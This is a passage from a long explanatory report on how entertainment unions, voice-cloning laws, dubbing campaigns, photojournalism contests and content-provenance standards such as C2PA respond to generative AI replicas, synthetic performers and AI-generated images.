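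The producer has to show that a synthetic adds value over a digital replica of a real actor as well as over the actor in person, which may narrow the use of synthetics even more. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetics by pointing to scenes that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a person. A replica can also perform those scenes, and the actor it is based on has to consent and gets paid. Crabtree-Ireland sees "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If he is right, few synthetics could meet the requirement.

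Using an actor's replica preserves less work than having the actor on set. An actor whose replica does the dangerous scenes gets paid, but the stunt performer who would have done them may not.

Other parts of the text are weaker than the union's account of them:

- Producers agree only that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic without significant additional value. The union may arbitrate any violation of these terms, but an arbitrator would first have to decide how someone violates a statement of intention.
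- Nobody defined "significant additional value". The commercials contract forbids using synthetics to save money, but the summary of the studio contract contains no such sentence. A producer could argue that money saved on actors paid for better effects, and so added value to the picture.
- A generated figure with a human voice is not a synthetic at all. A studio could hire one voice actor, generate the face and body, and avoid the test, though it would at least have hired someone.

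Crabtree-Ireland responds to the complaint about vagueness that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". A studio that goes ahead without the union's agreement can't know what an arbitrator will decide or how large the damages will be. He also expects the whole process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around bookings for stages and crews.

A month of bargaining deters producers least when they stand to save the most. From September 2026, an actor on the lowest-budget union films costs $257 a day plus 22 percent in benefit contributions, or about $314, according to SAGindie's *NOTICE* (2026). No sensible producer would bargain for a month to save that on a few days' work. But a studio planning a series two years ahead could allow for the month, and it might save millions. Uncertainty about arbitration also works against the union, since an arbitrator who accepted one producer's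 weak excuse would encourage others to try it.

Several gains concern consent. Studios could previously use a replica to dub an actor's performance into another language without asking, but they will need permission for films that start shooting from July 2027. This gives the original actor a say and perhaps a fee, but it does not protect dubbing actors, who lose the work if the original actor agrees. Producers also may not use an actor's replica during a strike for work the actor could have refused. The union badly needed that rule, because a strike has little force if studios can keep using replicas of the strikers. The talent agents' summary lists no similar rule for synthetics.

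### Notice of AI training

The WGA's 2026 agreement keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license members' scripts to train an AI system. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any". In 2023 the guild wanted to stop such training altogether.

The duty to give notice applies only if the license goes to an unaffiliated company, the studio gets paid for it, and the AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trained its own private model on scripts would owe no notice. The guild can still raise the matter at the AI meetings it may request twice a year, and it keeps its rights under labor law to demand information. SAG-AFTRA's studio contract contains nearly the same duty for recorded performances.

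Advertisers conceded much more than the studios did. Under the commercials contract, nobody may train generative AI on the performers' work without the union's consent, a restriction that SAG-AFTRA (2025) called the first of its kind. Advertisers probably gave up more because old commercials are worth almost nothing, while a studio's film library is valuable to license. Both unions made the same argument about consent, but what they won seems to have depended on how much it would cost the other side.

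### What the members gave up, and who isn't bound

A union negotiating a contract has to weigh AI terms against everything else its members want, a trade that a campaign for a labeling law doesn't involve. The writers' priority in 2026 was their health fund, which was short of money because costs had risen and there were fewer jobs. The WGA expects the deal to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, $280 million of it in new money from the companies. In return, the writers accepted higher premiums and a raise of only 1.5 percent in most minimums for the first year. The modest AI terms are therefore some evidence of how writers ranked the threat, but they may also reflect what the studios would have demanded in return for better ones.

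Actors ratified their contract on June 4 with 91.4 percent in favor on a turnout of 19.3 percent, Screen Daily reported, so about 18 percent of eligible members voted for it. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, described the talks as drama-free and said a strike was never likely. Low turnout is normal when people expect a deal to pass, so it is poor evidence of either enthusiasm or anger.

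Some union members were unhappy with the contracts. Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* quotes an article saying that some actors will see "anything short of an outright ban" as a failure. From further left, the World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) calls the actors' and writers' contracts a "coordinated betrayal" by union officials.

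The critics are right that the unions gave up their strongest leverage by never seriously threatening to strike, but a strike probably would not have won a ban. The writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a rule on credit and pay that still lets studios generate scripts with AI. A ban would also have bound only the studios that signed it.

That limit is the hardest objection for the unions to answer. A company that never signs can cast a whole film with generated actors and owe SAG-AFTRA nothing, and every charge on synthetics in union productions adds to its cost advantage. The unions can partly respond by forbidding members to let non-union productions use their replicas in work the union covers. This hurts companies that want a known face, but not those willing to use an invented one.

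The same problem arises inside the big studios. If they move beyond experimenting with micro-dramas, very short serials watched on phones, the union can ask to negotiate terms. If that fails, it can only publish recommendations for actors to use in their own negotiations. Synthetic performers seem likely to appear first in low-budget serials, which depend little on famous actors.

The actors' contract runs until June 30, 2030. The studios proposed the fourth year, and the union accepted it only once they had made it worthwhile, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). SAG-AFTRA has since agreed to four-year contracts in television animation too, which members ratified in October, Ray (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that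 bargaining over real projects will make it easier to negotiate more concrete terms next time. But four years is a long wait for a definition when AI is improving every few months, and until then arbitrators will have to work out what "significant additional value" means.

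## Voice actors and the laws on cloned voices

Consent terms in union contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and much voice work, from audiobooks to telephone menus, is done without a union contract. Voice actors have therefore asked for laws as well. Their interest here is close to everyone else's, because a narrator who wants to stop a stranger from selling a clone of her voice needs much the same right as a private person who has been impersonated.

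In January 2024 a clip spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police said the school's athletic director had generated it. Eiswert didn't earn money from his voice, so his case for a legal remedy didn't depend on anyone's livelihood.

### Why voice actors were exposed early

A speech generator learns how text corresponds to sound from many hours of transcribed recordings of many people. To clone a voice, the program converts a sample of the person's speech into numbers that describe features such as pitch, timbre and accent, then uses those numbers to read new text aloud in that voice. In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that needed only a three-second sample. A developer with hours of one person's speech can make a better copy by training the model further on those recordings.

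Voice actors' recordings are well suited to voice cloning because they are long, clean, free of background music, and come with a script for every word. Their clients buy a sound file, so a generated file can replace it without anyone having to match a face. Many voice actors also work alone, selling through online marketplaces to buyers they never meet.

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, a couple who work as voice actors, sold recordings of their voices in 2019 and 2020. According to their lawsuit, the buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells generated voices, and said they wanted the recordings for research and test scripts. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. In 2023 Lehrman heard what sounded like his own voice on a podcast, and the couple say Lovo was selling his voice under the name "Kyle Snow".

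In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss *Lehrman v. Lovo*, rejecting the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. Copyright protects a particular recording, and American law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates it. But he let the couple pursue claims for breach of contract, for deceptive business practices, and under New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids commercial use of a person's voice without written consent. At that stage he had to assume that their account was true, so Lovo could still win on the facts.

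The ruling gives some support to people who think existing law is enough. The Motion Picture Association (2024) told Congress that people in virtually every state could already sue over an unauthorized likeness in an advertisement or on merchandise, whatever technology produced it. These state laws protect the "right of publicity", a person's right to control commercial use of their identity. But the laws vary, and Tennessee's did not mention voices until 2024. Many would also give little protection against a cloned voice in a new song, because a song is neither an advertisement nor merchandise.

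### Four measures

Legislators have tried several ways to fill the gap:

| | What it gives | Who can use it | Main limits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | A right to sue over unauthorized use of a voice or likeness, and over tools made mainly to copy a particular person | Any individual, their heirs, and record labels | News, comment, satire and some portrayals, as far as the First Amendment protects them | In force since July 1, 2024 |
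| California's AB 2602 | Makes some contract clauses on digital replicas unenforceable | People who sell personal or professional services | Covers only replicas that replace the person's own work | In force since January 1, 2025 |
| California's SB 1111 | Extends the right of publicity and the crime of false impersonation to digital replicas | Anyone copied, and prosecutors | The right to sue covers only advertising and goods | Law since September 30, 2026 |
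| Federal NO FAKES Act | A national right to authorize digital replicas, with a procedure for removing them from websites | Any individual, their heirs, and, as introduced, record labels | News, documentary, satire, libraries, fleeting uses | Out of committee, blocked on the Senate floor |

Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2024), or ELVIS Act, gives "every individual" a property right in their voice, and counts a simulation as that person's voice if listeners can readily identify it. Representative William Lamberth and Senator Jack Johnson sponsored the act, and both houses passed it unanimously. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), commercial misuse is also a misdemeanor, and a court can triple the damages if the user knew the replica was unauthorized.

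The right belongs to everyone, but JD Supra quotes Governor Bill Lee thanking legislators for protecting "our best-in-class artists and songwriters". The act also lets a record label sue when somebody copies a singer under exclusive contract to it. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* points out that this spares the singer the cost of a lawsuit. A freelance voice actor who works for dozens of clients has no label to sue on her behalf.

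California's AB 2602, written by Assemblymember Ash Kalra and backed by SAG-AFTRA, covers replicas that performers agree to. Under the statute, section 927 of the Labor Code, a clause that lets a replica replace a person's services is invalid only if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. The law therefore allows a vague clause if the performer had a lawyer, and a specific one even if she signed alone. SAG-AFTRA's summary describes a stricter rule, under which a clause is invalid if either safeguard is missing.

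SB 1111 covers digital replicas made without consent. Its sponsor was 11:11 Media, Paris Hilton's company, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Digital replicas* (2026) lists SAG-AFTRA, the state's labor federation and RAINN, an organization against sexual violence, among its supporters. Senator Angelique Ashby, who also wrote the advertising label law, had tried a year earlier with SB 11, which would have required companies that offer cloning tools to warn users that misuse could be illegal. The tech industry and the Chamber of Commerce opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it because of the warning. Ashby left the warning out of SB 1111, and in April 2026 the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Digital replicas* (2026) listed no known opposition.

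Companies apparently accepted a right to act against people who misuse cloning tools, as long as it placed no duties on the people who sell them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Digital Dignity Act* (2026) describes a bill that would have added such duties, SB 1142. It would have required large platforms that let users create replicas to also let them revoke access to their own replicas and report unlawful ones. The bill passed two committees with no votes against it, then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to LegiScan's *Digital Dignity Act* (2026).

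Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in Congress in May 2026. It was the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, with backing from Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. On September 30 Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It had not become law by early December.

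The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would make people liable for publishing a replica that they know is unauthorized. Under the bill as introduced, a notice that AI made the replica would not be a defense, which is consistent with a rule based on consent.

### Who takes down the parody

The strongest objections to the federal bill come from defenders of online speech. Trendacosta (2026) writes in *Tell Congress*, for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the bill would create "another layer of internet censorship" instead of targeting the real harms to privacy. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* also lists the American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, among the critics. NetChoice has a financial interest because its members would have to process the complaints, but its argument that websites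 would remove lawful material is sound.

Suppose a website receives a complaint about a song that mocks a politician in a cloned version of his own voice. The bill exempts satire, so the song may well be lawful. But as introduced, the bill makes a website that has tried in good faith to comply liable for $25,000 per work if it leaves up a replica that turns out to be unlawful. If the song earns the website $100, the website should expect to lose money by keeping it online whenever the complaint has more than a 0.4 percent chance of being right. A provision that reduces damages for reasonable mistakes would not help, because it covers only mistakes about whether something is a replica, and the song clearly is one.

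The sponsors responded by adding a way to contest removals and making anyone who knowingly sends a false complaint liable for at least $25,000. But the singer has to sign the counter-notice in front of a notary and agree to be sued in federal court, and the website can still decline to restore the song, so many amateurs would give up.

### Signing the voice away

When people can sell a right, they may also sign it away on bad terms. Jennifer Rothman, a University of Pennsylvania law professor and leading scholar of the right of publicity, has warned for years that aspiring musicians, actors and models "routinely sign predatory blanket, long-term" agreements to get a record deal, a role or a photo shoot. The Assembly committee quoted that passage in its analysis of SB 1111.

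Rothman made this argument at a House hearing in February 2024, which she later described in *House Hearing on AI Takes Seriously the Dangers of Transferring Rights* (Rothman, 2024). She said that if Taylor Swift's first label had acquired permanent rights to her voice and likeness, it could release new "Swift" songs forever and even sue Swift for singing in her own voice. The country singer Lainey Wilson, who testified for one of the bills, acknowledged that she would have lacked the bargaining power to keep such rights when she started out.

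Later versions of the NO FAKES Act dealt with the worst of this by barring living people from assigning the right to anyone else and limiting their licenses to ten years. A license must also be in writing and include a "reasonably specific description" of the uses. Rothman still objected in *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that an "authorized representative", such as a manager, could sign a license without the person's knowledge. The committee's 2026 amendment requires living adults to sign for themselves.

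Rothman's other objections remain. Suppose a 22-year-old singer signs a ten-year license covering "recordings and promotional videos". The label could generate hundreds of songs in the tenth year and keep selling them after the license ends, because the bill allows continued use of replicas made under a license. A court would also have to decide whether the description was specific enough. Rothman wants the bill to require a lawyer for these deals. That would help the singer, though a lawyer the label recommends and pays might not help her much.

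The licensing limits do not apply where a union contract covers replicas. This exemption benefits SAG-AFTRA members, who may do better under their union's terms, while non-union voice actors must rely on the statute. Rothman notes that members who signed bad agreements before joining could still be bound by them.

Tennessee's law is less clear. Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, found that it kept older language calling the right "freely assignable and licensable", while the new sections seem to require the individual's own authorization. A singer who had signed away all their rights might therefore still be able to object, but nobody will know until a court rules.

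### Does any of this help a fraud victim?

Politicians often justify these rights by pointing to fraud. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) refers to "scammers and online predators". The Assembly committee's paper describes an early 2024 case in which a multinational company lost $25.6 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call where everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was a deepfake.

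A right over one's own voice would have helped very little in that case. The right belongs to the person copied, here the financial officer, and the company that lost the money already had a claim for fraud but would have difficulty finding the criminals. A removal procedure doesn't help either, because a live call leaves nothing on a website to remove. The same limits apply when a grandmother wires money after a call in her grandson's voice.

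The tool provisions of the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act would probably not reach the software behind impersonation calls made with cloned voices. Both cover products whose main purpose is to copy a particular identified person, which excludes a general service that clones any sample a user uploads. The NO FAKES Act would also cover such a service if the company advertised it for copying a named person without permission. SB 1111's criminal provisions are more useful because they settle whether using a generated voice counts as impersonation, but prosecutors still have to find the caller.

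The rights are more useful to people like Eiswert, whose copied voices circulate publicly. As introduced, the federal bill would let him demand removal, ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the uploader, and claim at least $5,000 per work from an individual, plus legal fees if he won. In a hearing that Tech Policy Press transcribed, Coons described an earlier draft as broader than state laws, which often focus on celebrities. The basic right is broader, which makes it hard to dismiss the voice actors' campaign as a trade protecting itself.

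Some of the additions mainly serve the famous. In 2024 the consumer group Public Knowledge complained that the bill put the entertainment industry first, citing the 70 years of protection it gave after death. The current text protects everyone for ten years after death, but heirs can renew that protection only if they keep using the voice or likeness in public. A recording or film still on sale now counts as use. Tennessee has a similar rule. Elvis Presley's estate can meet that condition by keeping his records on sale, while the heirs of someone who never performed would have to start licensing that person's voice or likeness.

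Replica laws generally require that a voice be "readily identifiable" as a particular person's, but millions of people may know how a voice actor sounds without knowing who she is. Her clients and colleagues could identify her voice, and the original recordings may prove where the copy came from, but judges have yet to settle how many people must be able to recognize her.

### The video-game strike

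SAG-AFTRA struck against major video-game companies, including Activision and Electronic Arts, from July 26, 2024, to June 11, 2025, mostly over AI. The union said the companies would not promise to protect all the performers the contract covered. Its main concern was the people who supply a character's movements, whom players could not recognize. If protection applies only to replicas in which the audience can identify the performer, a stunt performer whose recorded falls are used to train a program to generate new ones may not be protected.

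Members ratified the resulting contract in July 2025 with about 95 percent in favor. It requires consent and disclosure when a company uses a digital replica. Performers can also suspend their consent to the generation of new material during a strike, a protection much like the one film actors won in 2026. The contract raised pay by 15.17 percent immediately, with further raises of 3 percent a year.

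In May 2025, during the strike, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who talked with players in an AI-generated version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the previous year, and his family had agreed to the use of his voice. SAG-AFTRA still filed a labor charge against an Epic subsidiary, arguing that the company had replaced the work of union members, including actors who imitate Jones's Vader, without bargaining over the change. The union said it respected the estate's right to control his replica. Its complaint was about its members' livelihoods, which even a perfect consent law would not have addressed.

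None of the four measures gives anyone a right to refuse a synthetic voice that copies nobody. Performers may still object to the use of their recordings in training, but the person who would have read the lines often had no part in those recordings. The remaining protections come from other rules, such as California's label requirement for advertising, which covers generated voices, although New York's exempts audio.

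### Dubbing and the national language

Dubbing actors outside the United States also make a cultural argument. In France and Germany, most viewers of a popular American film hear it in their own language, and the same local actor often voices a Hollywood star for decades. The French campaign #TouchePasMaVF ("hands off my French version") presents dubbing as part of the country's culture and calls for it to be "created by humans for humans". That amounts to a human-only rule, which would apply even if every performer had consented to a clone.

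In January 2025 the company ElevenLabs announced that, for the film *Armor*, it had recreated the voice of the late Alain Dorval, who had dubbed Sylvester Stallone for decades. His daughter Aurore Bergé, a government minister, objected that the family had agreed only to a test. The campaign would presumably have opposed the film even if she had approved.

German dubbing actors asked for rules closer to the American laws. By mid-2025, a petition by their association, the VDS, had gathered more than 75,000 signatures calling for explicit consent to AI training, fair pay and labels. Their slogan, "Let's protect artistic, not artificial, intelligence", also appealed to culture, but the demands would still let a studio use a voice if its owner agreed. In early 2026, some of the actors boycotted Netflix over a contract clause on the use of their recordings for AI training.

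Neither campaign had won a statute specifically on dubbing by the end of 2025. The clearest victory came under older law on personality rights, when a Berlin court in August 2025 ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for using an AI imitation of Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, in two videos. The sum was based on what a license would have cost. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, but its definition covers content that resembles existing people, so it probably wouldn't include a generated German voice that resembles nobody's.

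The cultural argument deserves some weight. A dubbing actor and the writer who adapts the script decide how a joke or an insult sounds in French, and a foreign studio that automated the job might take less care over it. But audiences can judge much of a dub's quality for themselves. The cultural argument also supports cheap dubbing in languages that studios now ignore. A Breton speaker who can see hardly any new films in Breton loses nothing if a generated voice dubs one, and might reasonably prefer that version to a French one.

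## Photographers, contest rules and camera records

News photographers have a stronger argument than actors or musicians that AI-generated work deceives its audience. People who watch a dubbed film can judge much of the dub by listening to it, but readers who see a news photograph of a bombed street rely on the photograph as evidence that a bomb fell there. If a program generated the picture, it is worthless as evidence, however realistic it looks. A reader fooled by it believes an event happened when it may not have, whereas a viewer who takes a generated face in a car advertisement for a real one may believe nothing false about the car.

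Most photographers don't work in news, though, and their interests differ. A commercial photographer who shoots watches or hotel rooms sells attractive pictures, usually retouched, to clients who know about the retouching. Stock photographers license pictures of handshakes and sliced lemons, which an AI generator can now supply for less. They mainly worry about their livelihood, and about consent if an AI company trained its generator on their work. Some art photographers want to use the generators. When any of these people argue that the public must be able to trust photographs, they rely on a reputation that photojournalists earned.

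### "AI is not photography"

In April 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen went on stage in London to refuse a Sony World Photography Award. His entry, *The Electrician*, looks like a black-and-white portrait of two women from different generations, but he had made it with AI image generators. Eldagsen (2023) explained in *Sony World Photography Awards 2023* that he had entered to find out whether competitions were prepared for AI images, and concluded that they were not.

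Each side accused the other of dishonesty. The organizers called the entry a "deliberate attempt at misleading us", according to Seymour (2023) in *The camera never lies?*. Eldagsen admits that he submitted the picture without saying how he made it, since the rules allowed "any device". But he says he told the organizers on March 3, the day after they told him he had won. By his account, they let him keep the award, announced the winners on March 14 without mentioning AI, and answered reporters' questions with general remarks about photography's ability to adapt. The organizers later said that they had known about the AI and that the category welcomed experimental methods, according to Australian Photography's *Artist refuses prize for AI creation at Sony World Photo Awards*. Still, they seem not to have told the public about it until he refused the prize.

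Eldagsen mainly argued that photographs and AI images should have separate competitions, and he adopted another photographer's word for the new field, "promptography". This is a claim to jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, but Eldagsen worked on both sides of the boundary he was drawing. He had been a photographer for 30 years and was now teaching online courses in AI image-making, so he stood to gain if people recognized promptography as a separate craft.

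### World Press Photo opens a category and closes it

World Press Photo, a foundation that runs a leading international photojournalism contest, faced the same question that November. It had joined a working group with people from Magnum Photos, a photographers' cooperative, and the American National Press Photographers Association. The foundation reasoned that AI generators "cannot create photographs" because a photograph records light from a physical moment. It banned generated material from its three main categories but allowed it in the fourth, Open Format, which was meant for innovative techniques. Open Format entries still had to be built around camera photographs, and entrants had to declare any generative AI.

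Scores of photojournalists protested in an open letter that called AI images "devoid of any connection to the real world", according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023). One prize-winning photojournalist told Blind, a photography magazine, that his award now felt less valuable. He pointed out that colleagues took great risks for their pictures and that 50 journalists had died in six weeks of the war in Gaza. On November 20 the World Press Photo foundation yielded and extended its ban on generated images to Open Format. It announced the change in *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories* (2023).

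The photographers were protesting about what the prize certifies, and deception had little to do with it. Entrants would have had to declare their use of AI, and the foundation could have told visitors in a caption. The photographers had a point, since a prize for bearing witness means less if part of the winning picture shows something nobody witnessed. Their victory also did very little harm to other people, because artists who use AI can show their work elsewhere.

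The foundation later added a note to its original announcement saying that it had never consulted the working group's members about the contest rules. Some members presumably did not want to be blamed for the rules.

### What a news photographer may do to a picture

The ban still stands for the 2027 contest, which was due to open for entries on December 1, 2026, according to World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions*. The detailed rules for the 2026 contest, set out in World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, restrict much more than AI:

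| What the photographer does | Contest rule |
|---|---|
| Crops out irrelevant detail, or removes sensor dust | Allowed |
| Uses AI to reduce noise, adjust color and contrast, or select objects | Allowed within limits that the organizers and jury decide |
| Uses generative fill, or enlarges the picture with AI | Disqualified |
| Adds or removes a person, an object or a shadow | Disqualified |
| Combines several exposures or stitches a panorama | Not accepted |
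| Directs the subject of a portrait | Allowed if the caption says so |
| Stages an event to mislead viewers | Forbidden |

The photographer Dewis adds in *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph* that phone pictures qualify only if taken in standard mode, without portrait effects or HDR, which blends several exposures. He complains that these rules exclude a good deal of honest photography. He is right, since a stitched panorama of a flooded valley may show the flood better than any single frame. The difference between allowed and banned AI tools is also a matter of degree. The foundation bans AI enlargers because they introduce new information, but noise-reduction software also estimates what the sensor failed to record clearly.

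The strictness is still good evidence that photojournalists mean what they say. According to World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*, the contest introduced its first rule against manipulation in 2009, and since 2014 it has required entrants who reach the later rounds to submit their original camera files. Both rules came long before AI generators threatened anyone's income, and both restrict the photographers themselves. The dairy farmers, by contrast, restricted yellow dye in margarine but kept using it in butter.

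One rule does favor the profession, since only photographers who prove they are professionals may enter. The foundation lists this among its defenses against fakes, and professionals do have reputations to lose. But being a professional did not stop Allan Detrich of the *Toledo Blade*, an American newspaper, from adding balls to his pictures and removing feet from them, according to Fstoppers' *Content Credentials (Probably) Won’t Save Photojournalism*. Often the only witness to an event is a bystander with a phone, and the contest's analysts could examine a bystander's original file just as easily as a professional's.

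### How a camera signs a picture

Contest organizers can demand the original file, but a newspaper's readers can't. The main attempt to give readers something similar is a technical standard for provenance data from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The public name for these records is Content Credentials. A signed news picture passes through four steps:

1. The camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, from the pixels and from details such as the time. It then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer installed at the factory. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a system of this kind.
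2. A photo editor at the newspaper crops the picture. Her software adds a second signed record, which identifies the first picture as the "parent" and lists the crop, as C2PA explains in its guidance for developers.
3. The newspaper publishes the picture and can add its own signature.
4. The reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures. If anyone has changed the picture since the last signature, the check fails.

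In practice the third step may break the chain. The camera's record can reveal where the photographer was and when, which may endanger her or her sources. The news industry's technical standards body therefore advises publishers to remove all earlier records and add a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for (IPTC, 2026). This is sensible, but readers still have to trust the newspaper.

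A valid signature also doesn't prove that the caption is true or that nobody staged the scene. A camera pointed at a screen will sign a photograph of a generated picture, so Sony's system for news agencies also records depth, which can show whether the subject was a solid object (Pennington, 2025). In 2025 someone discovered that Nikon's Z6 III could combine a fake image with a real photograph and give the result a valid signature. Nikon revoked its certificates, according to Wikiwand's *Content Credentials*.

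Apple released its own system on the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple (2026) criticizes C2PA because its records begin after capture, so an attacker could tamper with a picture before it is signed without viewers noticing. If the photographer chooses a special mode, the new phone's image sensor signs the raw pixels. Apple's servers later turn this "digital negative" into a viewable reference picture with as little processing as possible. The photographer can edit her ordinary copy freely, and anything she erases remains in the reference picture. This seems better for news than a list of edits, because the viewer can see what changed.

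### Lost on the way to the reader

Many people see news pictures on social media, where the records usually disappear because the platform makes a smaller or more compressed copy of each upload and leaves the record out. In *C2PA Investigations* (2025), Bray, a software developer who likes the C2PA standard, reported having "a freaking hard time" finding one signed photograph online that commercial products had made and processed from start to finish. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) found that in April 2026 pictures on Instagram and X still reached viewers without verifiable provenance, even if the photographer had signed them. LinkedIn shows a small mark on signed pictures but strips the record from the copy it displays, so readers can't check it for themselves.

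A publisher can partly remedy this by keeping a copy of the record in a database and linking it to the picture with an invisible watermark or a "fingerprint" computed from how the picture looks. Anyone who finds a stripped copy can then look up the record. But watermarks and fingerprints sometimes fail to match, or match the wrong picture, and someone has to pay for the database.

Platforms do better at recognizing AI images, though not consistently. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) describes a March 2026 test by Indicator, a publication about digital deception. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything the testers had made with OpenAI's models. But Pinterest missed Google's images, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some of Meta's. Instagram did not seem to read C2PA records, although its owner, Meta, sits on the committee that runs the standard.

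The other members of that committee are Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. More than 400 organizations belong to the coalition. Adobe sells editing software, Sony sells cameras and OpenAI sells image generation. All of them can support a voluntary standard because it doesn't stop them from selling anything, and it gives news agencies a reason to buy new equipment from camera makers. California has gone further with a law requiring camera makers to offer such records on new models from 2028.

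Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, writes that he and his colleagues at WITNESS, an organization that helps people document human rights abuses on video, began building such tools about 15 years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. The idea therefore did not begin with these companies or with professional photographers. WITNESS spoke to Apple in about 2016, with no immediate result. In Yandle's terms, WITNESS is a convincing Baptist because it sells neither cameras nor photographs.

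### Who can't sign

The standard is free, but the cameras, certificates and software needed to use it cost money. The first camera with Content Credentials built in, the Leica M11-P, cost almost $10,000. Canon offers its system on two cameras, specifically for news organizations. A publisher's certificate costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, and IPTC expects adapting a newsroom's software to cost more. Google's Pixel phones now sign pictures, which is bringing the price down, but most people in the world own neither a Pixel nor a new iPhone.

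Camera signatures are most useful against fakes if people distrust pictures without them. Suppose a news desk receives 1,000 pictures of a protest, 900 of them real and 100 generated, and no one can forge a signature. If 10 percent of the real pictures are signed, 910 pictures are unsigned and 11 percent of those are fake. That is barely more than the 10 percent among all the pictures, so an editor learns almost nothing from a missing signature. If 95 percent of the real pictures are signed, only 145 pictures are unsigned and 69 percent of those are fake. The editor would then be right to suspect unsigned pictures, but she would also suspect the 45 real ones.

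Goedecke makes the general argument in the title of *C2PA only works if everything is signed*. IPTC hopes that everything will eventually be signed, and writes that in future the absence of a record may be "signal enough" that a picture might not be trustworthy. It also mentions a study in which provenance labels increased people's trust in news platforms, an effect that would widen the gap between signed and unsigned pictures.

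The people behind the 45 real pictures are unlikely to be a random sample. WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn’t happen* (2019) pointed out that people documenting abuses may use a disposable phone, or avoid a verification app because being caught with one would be dangerous. WITNESS's *Tomorrow’s great digital divide* (2025) warned that people could trust one journalist's picture and reject another's because the second journalist lacks the tools. The coalition's own assessment of possible harms (C2PA, 2024) listed an "implied falsehood" around unsigned media and a "two tier trust system" that would favor larger news organizations, and rated both risks high.

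A photographer may have to reveal who she is to prove that a picture is real. IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant who used to work for Getty Images, as saying that nobody can have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity. He proposes that a trusted news organization check the photographer's identity and sign the picture for her, which suits people whom a news organization already knows. He seems too pessimistic, because Apple's design prevents outsiders from telling whether two of its reference pictures came from the same phone. A protester would still need to own an expensive phone and switch on the special mode in time.

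### "Made with AI"

Many photographers first noticed provenance data in the spring of 2024, when Meta began putting the label "Made with AI" on pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta chose which pictures to label using "industry standard" signals that generators and editing programs write into files. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites tests by PetaPixel in which using Adobe's generative fill on a "tiny speck" triggered the label. SmartCompany's *Photographers miffed as Meta slaps ‘Made with AI’ label on edited photos* reports that Matt Suess found it on his photograph of Mesa Arch. Mezha.Media reported that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on one of his photographs and suspected that a change in Adobe's crop tool had caused it.

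At the same time, many AI images went unlabeled, as heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated* pointed out. Both errors occurred because the label depended on signals in the image file. A photographer whose software recorded a small edit got the label, while someone who removed the signals from a generated picture could avoid it. Photographers who wanted to avoid the label therefore had a reason to remove the records meant to show that their work was authentic.

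Meta explained that retouching tools had written the signals that triggered its AI label into files with only minor changes. It renamed the label "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. The new wording was less insulting to photographers but also less informative, since viewers who didn't click would see the same label on a landscape photo with a speck removed as on a fully generated image.

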